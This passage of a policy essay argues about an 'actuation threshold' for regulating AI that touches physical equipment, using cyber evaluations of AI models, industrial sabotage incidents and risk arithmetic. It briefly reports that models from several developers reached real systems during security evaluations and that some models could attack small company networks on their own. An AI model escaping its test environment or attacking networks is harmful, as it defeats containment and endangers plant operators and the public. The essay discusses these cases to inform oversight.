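Zero Energy represents a company doing commercial research, not a power plant as its name might suggest, and the models only had to gain administrative control of one part of its network. The result is evidence about the first half of an attack on a plant, getting through the office systems, but it doesn't show what a model could do to a turbine afterwards.

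Access to such models is also spreading. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. It was well behind the leading American models, but its developer planned to let anyone download it, and a developer cannot cut off a user who runs a model on their own computer.

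In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. None of the models needed an actuator to do this. An inspector who listed the machines connected to each model would have found none, so a threshold based on that list would not have required stricter oversight.

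Martin adds that by September there was no sign of a surge in attacks to match the surge in software patches. Two months later, *Cyber chief*, from Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, led with a warning of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

Understanding a plant's industrial process may be harder for an attacker than breaking into its network. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who tampered with the valves of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer and destroyed its compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. This was one of about 40 incidents in a quarterly review by the security company Kaspersky. Only a handful of them reached machinery, mainly because few of the attackers understood the industrial process. General-purpose models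 can supply a good deal of engineering knowledge, so they might weaken this barrier as well as the network's defenses, though AISI's company ranges do not test for that.

The best protection is probably built into the machine. A spring-loaded relief valve has no network connection, so it works the same way whether a bad command comes from an approved controller, a criminal or a model operating outside its test environment.

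### Actuators that can do little harm

An actuation threshold also makes the opposite error, because it includes machines that can hardly hurt anyone. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner weighs 4 kilograms and moves at 0.3 meters per second. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed:

½ × 4 × 0.3² = 0.18 joules

A factory robot that swings a 20-kilogram load at 2 meters per second gives it 40 joules of kinetic energy, more than 200 times as much as a moving robot vacuum cleaner has. Both machines perform physical actuation, but the vacuum cleaner will bump into an ankle and turn around. Someone could trip over it, as they could over any small object on the floor.

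A regulator could exclude the vacuum cleaner by exempting machines below a certain speed, force and temperature. An inspector can measure all three, so the threshold would still be fairly easy to check.

The same exemption doesn't work for a room thermostat. The thermostat moves perhaps only a small switch, and the heat comes from a furnace with its own safety cutoff. A software fault that would only cause discomfort in most homes could kill a frail person during a winter storm. To decide whether the exemption should apply, the regulator would need to know about the furnace, the cutoff and the person in the room. A simple threshold was supposed to avoid this kind of risk assessment.

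The number of devices under common control also matters. If one company's software controls a million thermostats and each switches on a 3-kilowatt heater, a faulty update that turned on all the heaters at once would add 3 gigawatts of demand, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. That could strain an electricity grid even though no single thermostat is dangerous. It would then make sense to apply stricter assurance to the company's update system, and the thermostats could stay exempt.

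### When other rules can fill the gaps

A rule can be useful even if it misses some harms. Building codes, for example, leave food poisoning in restaurants to food inspectors. Supporters of an actuation threshold could likewise argue for leaving medical advice to medical law and network attacks to security law, and using the threshold for machines.

This is a good defense where another rule does apply. Software that analyzes medical images is already subject to the FDA's device rules. In plants that follow functional safety standards, a hazard analysis should include advisory software that leads operators to run the plant closer to a limit. Section 524B requires makers of connected medical devices to plan for intruders, whether or not the intruders use AI.

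Electricity grids have a similar rule. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that US federal auditors raised concerns about AI tools' access while checking power companies against the grid's security standards. Access to important systems triggers the standards, so they can cover an AI tool that nobody has authorized to move anything. They apply to the power company rather than the AI's developer, which makes sense because the power company can close the connection.

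The defense is much weaker for decision support that Congress has exempted. Hospitals can test such software themselves, and injured patients can sue. But the sepsis model's record suggests that hospitals may use a tool for years before anyone publishes a thorough test, and a patient whose doctor followed bad advice may never learn that software was involved. A food factory's network may also get far less outside scrutiny than a power company's.

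Even complete coverage would not be enough if the threshold pushed companies from one set of rules into a laxer one. Suppose 100 water plants use software to set disinfectant doses, and each has a 2% chance of a serious dosing error in a year, for an expected two errors in total. A new rule for software that controls equipment halves the risk, but 40 plants avoid the cost by switching to software that only recommends a dose. Their operators approve nearly everything, nobody checks the software, and the risk at these plants rises to 4%:

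(60 × 0.01) + (40 × 0.04) = 2.2 errors a year

The rule has made every plant it covers safer but the public slightly less safe. With these numbers, it reduces total errors only if the risk at the 40 advisory plants stays below 3.5%. Regulators could watch for this problem by requiring plants to report when they switch software from controlling dosing to advising on it, and by counting dosing errors at both kinds of plant.
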